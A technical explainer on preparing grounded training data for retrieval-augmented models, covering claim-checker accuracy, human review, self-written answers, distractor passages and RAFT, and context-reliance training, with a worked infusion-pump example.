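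LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* uses the main public test to rank models on how well they can tell whether a document supports a statement. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published systems reached about 79.5% in November 2026. They sell one of those systems, which combines a general frontier model with two decision models (which choose from fixed answers and attach a probability, without writing text). They also ran each part separately on a sample of 2,992 claims.

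| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The last column barely varies, while the middle columns differ a lot. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern on 495 claims. GPT-6 Astra and a cheap decision model called Jev had almost equal balanced accuracy (73.8% and 73.3%), but GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev passed 23.2%. For training data, this is probably the rate to compare, since the model learns to imitate the unsupported claims that pass. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. That difference matters for a service that checks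 every answer it gives, but a developer with 5,000 demonstrations of five claims each would pay about $220 to check them with GPT-6 Astra.

How much error stays in the data depends on how much was there to begin with. If $u$ is the share of claims that are unsupported before checking, $k$ the share of supported claims the checker keeps and $c$ the share of unsupported claims it catches, then the unsupported share among the claims that pass is

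$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)k}$$

Suppose the combined system checks 2,000 claims, of which 200 are unsupported. At the rates in the table, it passes 1,485 supported claims and 45 unsupported ones, which reduces the unsupported share from 10% of all claims to about 3% of those that pass. It also flags 470 claims, but 315 of these, about two thirds, are actually supported.

The errors have a worse effect on whole answers. If they are independent, a fully supported answer with five claims passes unflagged only $0.825^5 \approx 38\%$ of the time. A developer who deletes every flagged example would lose most of the good ones, especially long, detailed answers. *ScIRGen* (2025) found a similar problem with generated answers to scientific questions. Experts accepted 86% of the answers before filtering. A GPT-4 filter raised acceptance to only 89% and kept just 49% of the acceptable answers. Another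 filter, which measures whether the document makes a model more confident in the answer, raised acceptance to about 95%. Both figures come from a sample of 100, so the three-point gain from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

A flag is therefore a reason to check a claim but a poor reason to delete it automatically. Confidence scores can reduce the number of claims to check. Hobbs and Hinson report that when both decision models were confident a claim was supported, the models were right 98.7% of the time, but only a fifth of the claims could be settled this way.

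Checkers are less accurate on long documents and often miss small errors, and both weaknesses matter for manuals. The combined system's balanced accuracy fell from 81.0% on documents under 200 words to 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. In summaries of news articles, where the typical error is one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text, decision model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported claims. The combined system caught 33, partly because it checked each summary one sentence at a time.

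Checkers can also be too strict about figures. The combined system's rule for comparing numbers in the claim with numbers in the source rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 marked claims false for any rounding until the researchers changed its instructions to allow it. Allowing rounding suits economic statistics, but instructions for checking claims about an infusion pump should probably allow no rounding of doses, pressures or times.

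Developers who want to measure a checker on their own material can test it better with real drafts containing real mistakes than with planted errors, which can give badly misleading results. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on several benchmarks. The F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 99.6% on a benchmark whose errors came from a model told to make things up, but between 66% and 69% on errors that models had made naturally.

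### What human reviewers miss

All these scores are measured against human labels, which contain errors. Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 examples from their 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had people re-examine the cases where strong models gave a convincing argument against the label. At least 6.7% of the labels were wrong, and another 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. Some of the checkers' measured errors may therefore be due to faulty labels. Ambiguity often came from an incomplete document, such as one that gave only part of a person's name when the claim gave the full name.

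People also forgive small errors in a text that is mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared annotators' verdicts on whole summaries with the scores that five open models gave each sentence. By definition, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. But on two of the four benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. On one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that annotators had judged faithful. When an annotator checked 28 of those sentences against the sources, 22 were unsupported. The share of such summaries on the other three benchmarks was 2% to 14%.

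Single claims are easier to judge. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 cited claims. The paper also shows how automatic scoring can mislead. Its first scorer rated one system's citations as supported about twice as often as the other's, and a corrected scorer reversed the order. The human labels showed no reliable difference between the systems.

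A reviewer should see one claim at a time, beside its passage, rather than start from the whole answer. The developer should also have people label a sample of the claims that the automatic checker passed, because reviewing only flagged claims won't show the errors the checker missed.

### Who should write the answer

Experts know things the documents leave out, such as which step a nurse is likely to forget. But they are slow and expensive, and they write partly from memory even with the manual open. Their errors tend to be plausible, such as giving the procedure for last year's model of a device.

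Using a stronger language model to write the answers is much cheaper. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, can read a PDF handbook, generate questions and answers from each chunk, and check every answer against its chunk. It can use a different model as judge, since models tend to overrate their own answers, and can try to repair answers that fail before discarding them. The stronger model's answers need that check. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from Vectara that tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. The latest releases from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. A stronger model has also learned more than the one in training, so it may add a true background fact that seems too obvious to need a source but that the smaller model may never have learned.

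The third option is to have the model being trained write its own answers. The wording is then close to what the model already produces, and any background facts it adds are at least ones it was already likely to state. For GopherCite's first training set, the model wrote answers this way and people chose the good ones.

### Self-written answers with a reference answer as the judge's guide

In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) automated that selection. They started with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, and the RA-DIT data, which includes questions, reference answers and attached passages.

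For each question, the model wrote several candidate answers with the passages in the prompt and several without, plus some refusals. The same model then judged these responses with access to the reference answer. It did poorly at choosing among many candidates at once, so Finlayson and colleagues had it compare them in a knockout tournament. If no candidate matched the reference answer, the model chose one of the refusals. The selected response replaced the reference answer in the training example.

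The researchers trained one version of each model on the winners with ordinary SFT, and another with direct preference optimisation, using the winner as the preferred answer and a randomly chosen loser as the rejected one. They compared these versions with models trained on the reference answers, with and without passages. They tested the models on nine question-answering datasets, and a larger Llama model graded every answer as correct, incorrect or refused.

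Because the training encourages some refusals, plain accuracy would miss part of its purpose. Finlayson and colleagues used precision, the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and recall, the share of answerable questions that it got right. Nobody can observe directly whether a model would have answered a question that it refused. As a proxy, they counted a refusal as false if the passages contained the answer:

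$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{attempted}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{false refusals}}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 20, including 12 whose passages contained the answer. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/72, or 83%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 79%.

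The proxy for recall doesn't count wrong answers, so a model that attempts every question scores 100%, even if it misreads half the passages. It also doesn't count refusals of questions that the model could have answered from memory when the passages didn't help. It therefore measures how rarely a model refuses when the passages contain the answer, and only precision falls when the model misreads them.

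These are the results for the 70B model, in percent, with the change in refusals in percentage points.

| Further training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct, of all questions | Change in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 68.2 | – |
| Reference answers, no passages | 72.9 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 67.8 | −1 |
| Reference answers with passages | 75.2 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 70.0 | −1 |
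| Self-written answers | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 67.9 | +7 |
| Self-written answers, preference training | 77.1 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 72.7 | −2 |

Training on reference answers with passages did not change F1. Training on answers the model wrote itself raised F1 by three points, but the model didn't answer more questions correctly. The trained model refused more often, and the original model had correctly answered 54% of the questions it now refused. Preference training looks better on this evidence, because the preference-trained model answered 4.5 percentage points more of all questions correctly than the original model and refused slightly less often.

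The 8B model's F1 was 76.9 with no further training, 79.6 after training on reference answers and passages, 81.3 after training on self-written answers, and 81.5 after preference training. Training on the reference answers produced more than half of the total gain.

The largest differences appeared in a test without passages. Precision was 69.7% for the original model, 44.5% after training on reference answers with passages, 65.9% after training on self-written answers, and 71.1% after preference training. The model trained on reference answers also developed a habit of ignoring the question. When asked when the Orleans hotel in Las Vegas was built, it replied only that the Orleans was a hotel and casino in Las Vegas, although the passage gave the date. The grader counted such replies as refusals, which inflated that model's precision.

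These comparisons don't show that self-written answers are better than careful expert ones. The reference answers came from existing datasets of uneven quality, and most of the passages were attached after the answers were written. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that better data might shrink the gains. An expert who writes from the manual and checks every claim avoids one of the problems their method works around.

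Their method also has a drawback that matters more for specialist work than for trivia. If the model can't produce the expert's answer even with the passage in view, no candidate matches, and a refusal replaces the expert's answer. Suppose the model reads the code table correctly but doesn't warn the nurse about trapped fluid, and the judge rejects every candidate for that reason. The training example then demonstrates a refusal to a question that the expert had answered in full from the manual. The answers that remain are ones the model can already produce, and the data loses the hardest material, which was probably why the developer hired experts.

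The judge also compares candidates with the reference answer, not the passages. A correct answer written without the passages can therefore be selected and paired with a page that doesn't support it, so the model's own answers still need the claim check. A sensible compromise may be to keep the model's own answer if it passes both tests and use the expert's answer if no candidate does. Finlayson and colleagues didn't try this mixture.

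### A complete record for the infusion pump

We can now apply the whole procedure to the Corvane 3 answer. A nurse reports that the pump has stopped and is showing E-47. The developer picks two pages of the manual, one with the alarm codes and one on clearing alarms, and an expert writes a draft with six claims. Five are the same claims the expert made before. The sixth is that the infusion restarts by itself once the code clears, which the expert remembered from the Corvane 2.

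| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A downstream occlusion is a blockage between pump and patient, often a closed clamp or kinked line | None in the two pages | Keep as general knowledge |
| Trapped fluid can enter the patient all at once, so the nurse should relieve the pressure first | None in the two pages | Keep as general knowledge |
| E-47 on the Corvane 3 means a downstream occlusion | Alarm codes page | Supported |
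| The occlusion alarm on the Corvane 3 trips at 450 mmHg | Alarm codes page | Supported |
| Holding the Stop key for three seconds clears the code | Clearing alarms page | Supported |
| The infusion restarts by itself once the code clears | Clearing alarms page: it stays paused until the user presses Start | Contradicted; rewrite |

Whether the first two claims are supported depends on what counts as support. Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence alone had to be enough to show that the whole answer was true, and by that standard both claims fail. Nakano and colleagues also accepted common knowledge. The looser rule is better here, because the warning about trapped fluid is the most useful sentence in the answer. But knowledge that is common among nurses may be missing from a small model. Before keeping these claims, the developer should test the base model on them without the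 manual, as in Becker and colleagues' recall test. If the model can't recall the danger of trapped fluid, the developer should add a page that explains it, perhaps from a nursing textbook.

The expert confirms that the manual is correct about the Corvane 3 and replaces the failed claim with the information on the page. Deleting the claim would not be enough, because a nurse might then clear the code and walk away from a pump that isn't running. The replacement goes through the same check and passes.

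| Part of the record | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Document 1: Corvane 3 manual, alarm codes | E-47: downstream occlusion. The infusion stops. The occlusion alarm trips at 450 mmHg. |
| Document 2: Corvane 3 manual, clearing alarms | To clear an alarm code, hold the Stop key for three seconds. The infusion stays paused until the user presses Start. |
| Question | My Corvane 3 has stopped and is showing E-47. What should I do? |
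| Demonstrated answer | E-47 means a downstream occlusion: something is blocking the line between the pump and the patient, often a closed clamp or a kink. Fluid trapped behind the blockage can enter the patient all at once when the line clears, so relieve the pressure first. Once the line is clear, hold the Stop key for three seconds to clear the code. The infusion stays paused until you press Start. The alarm trips at 450 mmHg. |

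The documents and the question form the prompt. The table of claims stays out of the training text, but the developer should store it with the record. If the manufacturer changes the reset from three seconds to five, the developer can find every answer that must be rechecked by searching for claims linked to the page describing the reset.

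## Adding irrelevant passages so that the model learns to select

The training record for the Corvane 3 contains two pages of the manual, and both help to answer the question. Search results rarely contain only useful pages. A search for E-47 might also return a page about the older Corvane 2, a page on battery faults and a cleaning guide. Passages like these, which don't contain the answer, are distractors. A passage from which the answer follows is a supporting passage, which some papers call a golden or oracle passage.

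If every training prompt contains only supporting passages, the model never has to choose. Suppose each prompt has one page with one alarm pressure on it. The model can bring the loss close to zero by copying whatever pressure it finds, without checking which pump the page describes. Now add $m$ pages that each give the alarm pressure of a different pump. A model that still copies a pressure at random gives the right one a probability of $1/(m+1)$, and its loss on that token is

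$$-\ln\frac{1}{m+1} = \ln(m+1)$$

One competing pressure figure raises the loss to 0.69, and four raise it to 1.61. Unless the model memorises the answer, it can reduce this loss only by checking which pump each page is about. A cleaning guide doesn't raise the loss in this way because it contains no pressure figure to copy by mistake. By this reasoning, distractors on the same topic should teach selection much better than unrelated ones.

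### How easily distractors mislead models

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems that the models of the time could mostly solve and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. A problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for example, also mentioned the age of Claire's father. OpenAI's Codex, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was about something else. Codex solved every tested variant of only 6% of the problems, and the best of the basic prompting methods reached 18%.

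In the same experiments, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.8% when the worked example in the prompt also contained an irrelevant sentence. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information worked about as well (77.8%).

Models tested in 2026 lose much less, at least with real documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. They supplied the source document alone or with two or four others, each 10 to 40 pages long. They found on-topic documents by searching and checked that these didn't contain the answer. For unrelated documents, they used the on-topic documents from other questions, which kept the lengths similar.

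| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 unrelated | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 2 on-topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 4 unrelated | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and 4 on-topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

For gpt-5-mini, on-topic documents did more harm than unrelated ones of the same length, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two prompt sizes. The other two models showed no consistent difference.

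*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results with artificial distractors, which a language model wrote for each test question. On questions that needed several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with no distractor, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a distractor written for the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 with the same kind of distractor. Text written for a question is probably more misleading than most search results, so the figures from real documents are a better guide to ordinary use.

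Real search results can still be quite misleading for smaller models. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure this for any irrelevant passage. They give a model the question $q$ and the passage $p$, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

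$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They called a passage hard if this value was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly from the supporting passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 73.9% with a hard one. Across seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

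In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The supporting passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a popular misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Amiraz and colleagues also found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting. When they added a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, the irrelevant passages at the top were even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that looks relevant enough for a good search system to rank it highly is also likely to mislead the model reading it. Better search should therefore leave fewer wrong passages in the prompt, but the model will find the remaining ones harder to reject.

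### The RAFT recipe

Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, *RAFT*, 2024) is the best-known method for training models to cope with distractors. It builds each training example in four steps.

1. Take a question and the document that answers it. Some questions need two documents.
2. Add four distractor documents.
3. Give GPT-4 the question, the documents and the correct answer, and ask it to write out the reasoning. It must copy the sentences it relies on word for word and put them between special markers.
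4. Fine-tune the model with ordinary SFT to produce this reasoning, followed by the short answer.

They also leave the supporting document out of some examples, which is a separate choice with its own risks.

One of their examples is a HotpotQA question about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia passages.

| Part of the example | Content |
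| --- | --- |
| Supporting passage | The Oberoi family is known for its hotels, through the Oberoi Group |
| Distractor | A hotel in central Jakarta, operated by the Ritz-Carlton company |
| Supporting passage | The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi |
| Demonstrated answer | Quotes the first passage to link the family to the group, quotes the third to link the group to Delhi, and concludes "Delhi" |

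The Jakarta passage is a good distractor because it also mentions a hotel company and a city. A model that looked only for a city near the word "hotel" could choose either place.

The quotations probably help because they give the model more practice in selecting. If the demonstrated answer were just "Delhi", the model would have only that one word from which to learn which passage to use. When the answer has to quote the passage first, the model must find the right sentence to predict the quotation, and can then copy "Delhi" from it. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that training on short answers alone can reduce the loss quickly and lead to overfitting.

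The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and tested it on several datasets. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about medical research. The Hugging Face and Torch Hub datasets measure whether the model can write a correct API call from documentation.

| System | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 41.5 | 71.60 | 29.08 | 60.21 |
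| Llama 2 with retrieval | 0.03 | 58.8 | 26.43 | 8.60 |
| Ordinary SFT, no retrieval | 6.38 | 59.7 | 61.06 | 84.94 |
| Ordinary SFT with retrieval | 4.41 | 71.6 | 42.59 | 82.80 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 25.62 | 68.30 | 59.07 | 86.56 |
| RAFT | 35.28 | 73.30 | 74.00 | 84.95 |

On HotpotQA, RAFT scored 35.28 against 4.41 for ordinary SFT with retrieval, though GPT-3.5 with retrieval still did better. The written reasoning accounted for almost ten of RAFT's points. On Hugging Face, supplying documents to the model trained without them lowered its score from 61.06 to 42.59. *ChipLingo* found the same kind of damage in chip design. On Torch Hub, however, RAFT did no better than ordinary SFT without documents, and the written reasoning lowered RAFT's score slightly.

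### How much of the gain is selection

The HotpotQA result looks better than it is because the untrained model scored only 0.03. Even a weak model should score higher than that with the documents in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers, so some of the rise to 35.28 comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

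*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The version of Llama 2 used in the paper scored 3.30 on HotpotQA before this training. Training it with one document per question, which contained the answer where possible, raised the score to 30.67. Training it instead with a document taken from the search results for a different question raised the score to 31.01. The second model saw only irrelevant documents in training, so its gain can't have come from practice in finding answers in them.

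Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the RAFT experiment with the same model and dataset. They also tested it without the distractors, which helps separate the model's ability to read a passage from its ability to select the right one. These are the percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Training | Supporting passages only | With distractors |
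| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.07 | 8.72 |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.26 | 27.40 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 52.38 | 28.74 |
| RAFT | 54.20 | 39.48 |

Ordinary SFT with retrieval scored 27.40 here, compared with 4.41 in the original paper, so RAFT's lead shrank from 31 points to 12. Zhao and colleagues ignored capitalization and punctuation when they compared answers, which may explain part of the difference.

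Putting passages in the training prompts without written reasoning added 7 points when the test contained only supporting passages, but little more than 1 when it also contained distractors. Including the reasoning added about 2 more points without distractors and almost 11 more with them. In this experiment, most of the improvement in selecting came from showing the model how to pick out and quote the evidence, and little came from just having distractors in the prompt. Even the full method lost almost 15 points when distractors were present.

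Zhang and colleagues also state that they care only about RAFT's performance on the set of documents used in training, which they compare to studying for an open-book exam when the student already knows which book to expect. That suits a hospital with a fixed set of pumps, but the results don't show how well the model would answer questions from the manual of a pump bought next year. The equal scores on Torch Hub with and without documents suggest that some of the gain may also come from memorised content.

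### A thousand examples and a condition

Training for robustness doesn't need much data. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each example had one passage, which was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a result for a different question.

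| Training | Tested with the top result | With a low-ranked result | With a random passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No passages | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Top result only | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| Mixture | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

The model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1. The model trained on the mixture scored almost as high when given a random passage, so the random passage did little harm. Averaged over three datasets, training on the mixture beat training on top results by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.4 when they were low-ranked and 0.2 when they were top results. Top results are sometimes wrong too, so the model trained on them had already seen some realistic distractors.

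Yoran and colleagues also examined mistakes that an untrained model made only when given a passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases when the passage was low-ranked, but in only 37% when it was random. On-topic distractors therefore seem to cause mostly copying errors, while unrelated text often causes errors in some other way.

These experiments, like the mismatched passages in *RA-DIT*, require the model to already know the answer, which it usually doesn't with expert data. To avoid training their model to hallucinate, Yoran and colleagues dropped questions that a much larger model couldn't answer, though they acknowledge that the smaller model may still not have known the answers to the rest. For specialist facts, distractors should therefore accompany the supporting passage rather than replace it.

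Distractors may be more useful for training agents, which search repeatedly and can build on an early mistake. In *RAGShaper* (2026), removing distractors and other deliberate noise from a search agent's training data lowered its average score from 48.8 to 33.8.

Training with distractors can also make a model worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B on a broad mixture of tasks with distractors added. Its average score over eleven tests fell from 35.7 to 21.2 when the tests included random documents, and from 24.6 to 16.7 when they included distractors written for the question. They attribute the drop to forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs from the model instead of giving it answers to imitate, raised the original averages to 38.1 and 31.5. An extra reward for identifying the useful information raised them further, to 55.5 and 33.4.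 These results suggest that a model which already reasons well can lose some of that ability by imitating answers from elsewhere, though they aren't a direct test of RAFT because the training data was not limited to answers drawn from documents.

### The reactor operator examination

Most of these experiments used trivia or questions about Wikipedia. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used a specialist subject. Until 2021, people who wanted to operate a US nuclear reactor had to take a multiple-choice exam on reactor physics, plant components and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80%. The paper tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 14 of these exams, with 697 questions in total.

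For training, Gemini 3 Flash wrote step-by-step explanations for 3,577 other questions from the official question banks. One version of Gemma learned from the questions and explanations alone. The RAFT versions learned from the same explanations, with up to four passages from government engineering handbooks in each prompt. Because the explanations were identical, any difference came from the passages and not from the written reasoning. The Llama 2 experiments had not separated these two effects. The researchers tested every version with handbook passages, split either at a fixed length or at section headings.

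| Training | Fixed-length pieces | Sections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Explanations without passages | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Explanations with passages (RAFT) | 77.5% | 75.5% |

RAFT did worse by a little over two points in both cases. With fixed-length pieces, the model trained without passages passed 8 of the 14 papers and the RAFT model passed 5.

Hwang and colleagues suspect a mistake in how they built the data. Gemini wrote its explanations using passages from one search system, but the training prompts contained passages from another. An explanation could therefore rely on a fact missing from the training prompt it was paired with. The researchers have not yet measured how often this happened.

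Other explanations are possible. The handbooks are a clean and narrow collection, so the search may have returned few misleading passages for the model to learn to ignore. The researchers also did not make sure that a supporting passage was present, whereas the original recipe does so for most examples. They trained each version only once and ran no significance test, although RAFT did worse for both reactor types and both ways of splitting the handbooks. The exam is also a weak test of reading, because the model trained without passages scored 75.6% with no handbook.

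### Choosing the distractors

There is little evidence for any particular number of distractors. Zhang and colleagues trained models with different numbers and tested them on the top three search results. Three distractors worked best on Natural Questions, two on TriviaQA and one on HotpotQA, and training with none often gave worse results. They still used four in their main experiments. A sensible default is to match the finished system, so if it will show the model five passages, most training prompts should contain five. It is also reasonable to vary the number somewhat, since live prompts won't always be the same length. Long passages may force a smaller number, because the whole example has to fit within the length limit for training.

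Training with very hard distractors can raise a model's overall accuracy without making it better at using the passages it is given. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, using either ordinary search results or the most distracting passages they could find or generate. With the hard passages, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 49.4%, compared with 46.9% for ordinary results. All of that gain came from questions whose passages didn't contain the answer, where accuracy was 32.0% instead of 21.0%. When a supporting passage was present, accuracy was lower, at 59.8% instead of 62.4%. Half of the hard training examples had no supporting passage, so the model had practised answering from memory, which helps with trivia but not with questions about a pump it has never seen.

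The evidence for hard distractors is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, where they improved accuracy with a supporting passage on three of the four test sets. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also found that training with strong distractors helped on artificial mathematics problems, including ones unlike the training data. The choice may matter less for larger models. Ding and colleagues found that above about 3 billion parameters, training with a random document from the search results worked better than training with one chosen because it contained the answer.

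The simplest source of distractors is the search system itself. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) took them from its own search system so that the model would train on the same kind of wrong passages it would receive in use. The paper used only 150 to 200 examples for each collection of regulations. It also shuffled the passages. If the supporting passage always came first, the model could keep its loss low by always quoting the first passage, and it would then fail whenever the search ranked a wrong passage first.

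To match the live system, developers also need to split the training documents in the same way. In the reactor study, splitting by section worked better than fixed-length pieces before fine-tuning, but fixed-length pieces worked better afterwards. Developers who choose a passage length using the original model should therefore test it again on the fine-tuned one.

Each supposed distractor also needs checking, because search results often contain more than one passage that supports the answer. Amiraz and colleagues excluded any passage that contained the correct answer or, according to an entailment model, implied it. Suppose the hospital's search system returns six passages for the nurse's question about E-47.

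| Search result | Role in the training prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Corvane 2 manual, clearing alarms: the infusion restarts by itself | Distractor on the same topic |
| Corvane 3 manual, alarm codes | Supporting passage |
| Corvane 3 quick guide, which repeats the meaning of E-47 | Supporting passage; keep it as one or leave it out |
| Corvane 3 manual, battery faults | Distractor on the same topic |
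| Corvane 3 manual, clearing alarms: the infusion stays paused | Supporting passage |
| Corvane 3 manual, cleaning the case | Weak distractor |

The Corvane 2 page is the most useful distractor here because the expert mistakenly relied on it in the first draft, and a model could easily do the same. The demonstrated answer can first quote the meaning of E-47 and the restart instruction from the Corvane 3 manual, citing the manual by name, and then advise the nurse. If nurses don't need to see the quotations, the finished system can hide them.

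The question must also name the pump. If the nurse had written only "my pump has stopped", nothing in the prompt would show whether the Corvane 2 page or the Corvane 3 page applied, and training the model to choose the Corvane 3 page would teach it to guess.

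## Keeping the model from ignoring the documents

A model can have the right page in its prompt and still answer from memory. Suppose a hospital trains a model for several passes on its Corvane 3 demonstrations, and the model memorises that holding the Stop key for three seconds clears a code. The manufacturer then changes the reset to five seconds. The search system finds the new page, but the model still gives the nurse the old three-second instruction.

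Context reliance is the extent to which a model answers from the documents when they conflict with its parametric knowledge. Researchers usually measure it by taking a document that states a fact the model learned in training, changing that fact, and checking whether the model's answer changes too. The altered document is called a counterfactual document.

How often models follow a supplied document depends heavily on the test. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a benchmark called ConFiQA from altered passages about well-known people and places. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the simplest questions. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, reported 52.2% for GPT-4o on the same type of question. Part of the gap is probably because Bi and colleagues gave no credit to an answer that also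 mentioned the true fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed a single supplied document 94% to 100% of the time. The experiments below are still the main evidence on how training data changes context reliance, but they mostly use older or smaller models, so their figures may overstate the problem in the best current ones.

Training can teach a model which source to prefer only through examples where the document and the model's memory give different answers. If the model can't tell which of these demonstrations follow the document, it minimises its loss by giving the document's answer a probability equal to the share that do. Demonstrations that contradict or go beyond their documents lower that share. When document and memory agree, either source gives the right answer, and the model may come to depend on whichever is easier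 to use.

### Answers that do not follow from the document

Context noise means training examples whose answers do not follow from the supplied documents. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) studies its effects and proposes a remedy called knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). KAFT trains a model to rely on a relevant document first, then its own knowledge, and an irrelevant document last.

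Their definition of relevance is strict. A document on the right topic, or even about the right person, is irrelevant unless an answer follows from it. If $M$ is the pretrained model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ the question and $c$ the context (the passage in the prompt), the target is

$$M'(c + q) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer that } c \text{ supports} & \text{if } c \text{ is relevant} \\ M(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

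The training data has four kinds of context. Each demonstrated answer ends with a short label, so the model also practises judging the passage.

| Context | Demonstrated answer | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant passage | The correct answer | From context |
| Counterfactual passage | The false answer now in the passage | From context |
| Irrelevant passage | The pretrained model's own closed-book answer | Irrelevant context |
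| No passage | The pretrained model's own closed-book answer | Empty context |

The researchers built these examples from four public question-answering datasets. To make a counterfactual passage, they showed a language model, T5 XXL, examples of a game of inventing fake answers, then had it write a plausible fake answer to each question. They discarded fake answers that were too long or too close to the real one, and replaced every occurrence of the real answer in the passage with the fake one. For example, an altered passage about the end of the Warsaw Pact put the final meeting in Russia instead of Hungary.

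"Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory" tested models on altered passages about facts that all five of its pretrained models could recall, which makes the test hard. One passage placed Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. When asked which group the two men were in, the KAFT model answered "The Rolling Stones", while a model trained on noisy data answered "Pink Floyd".

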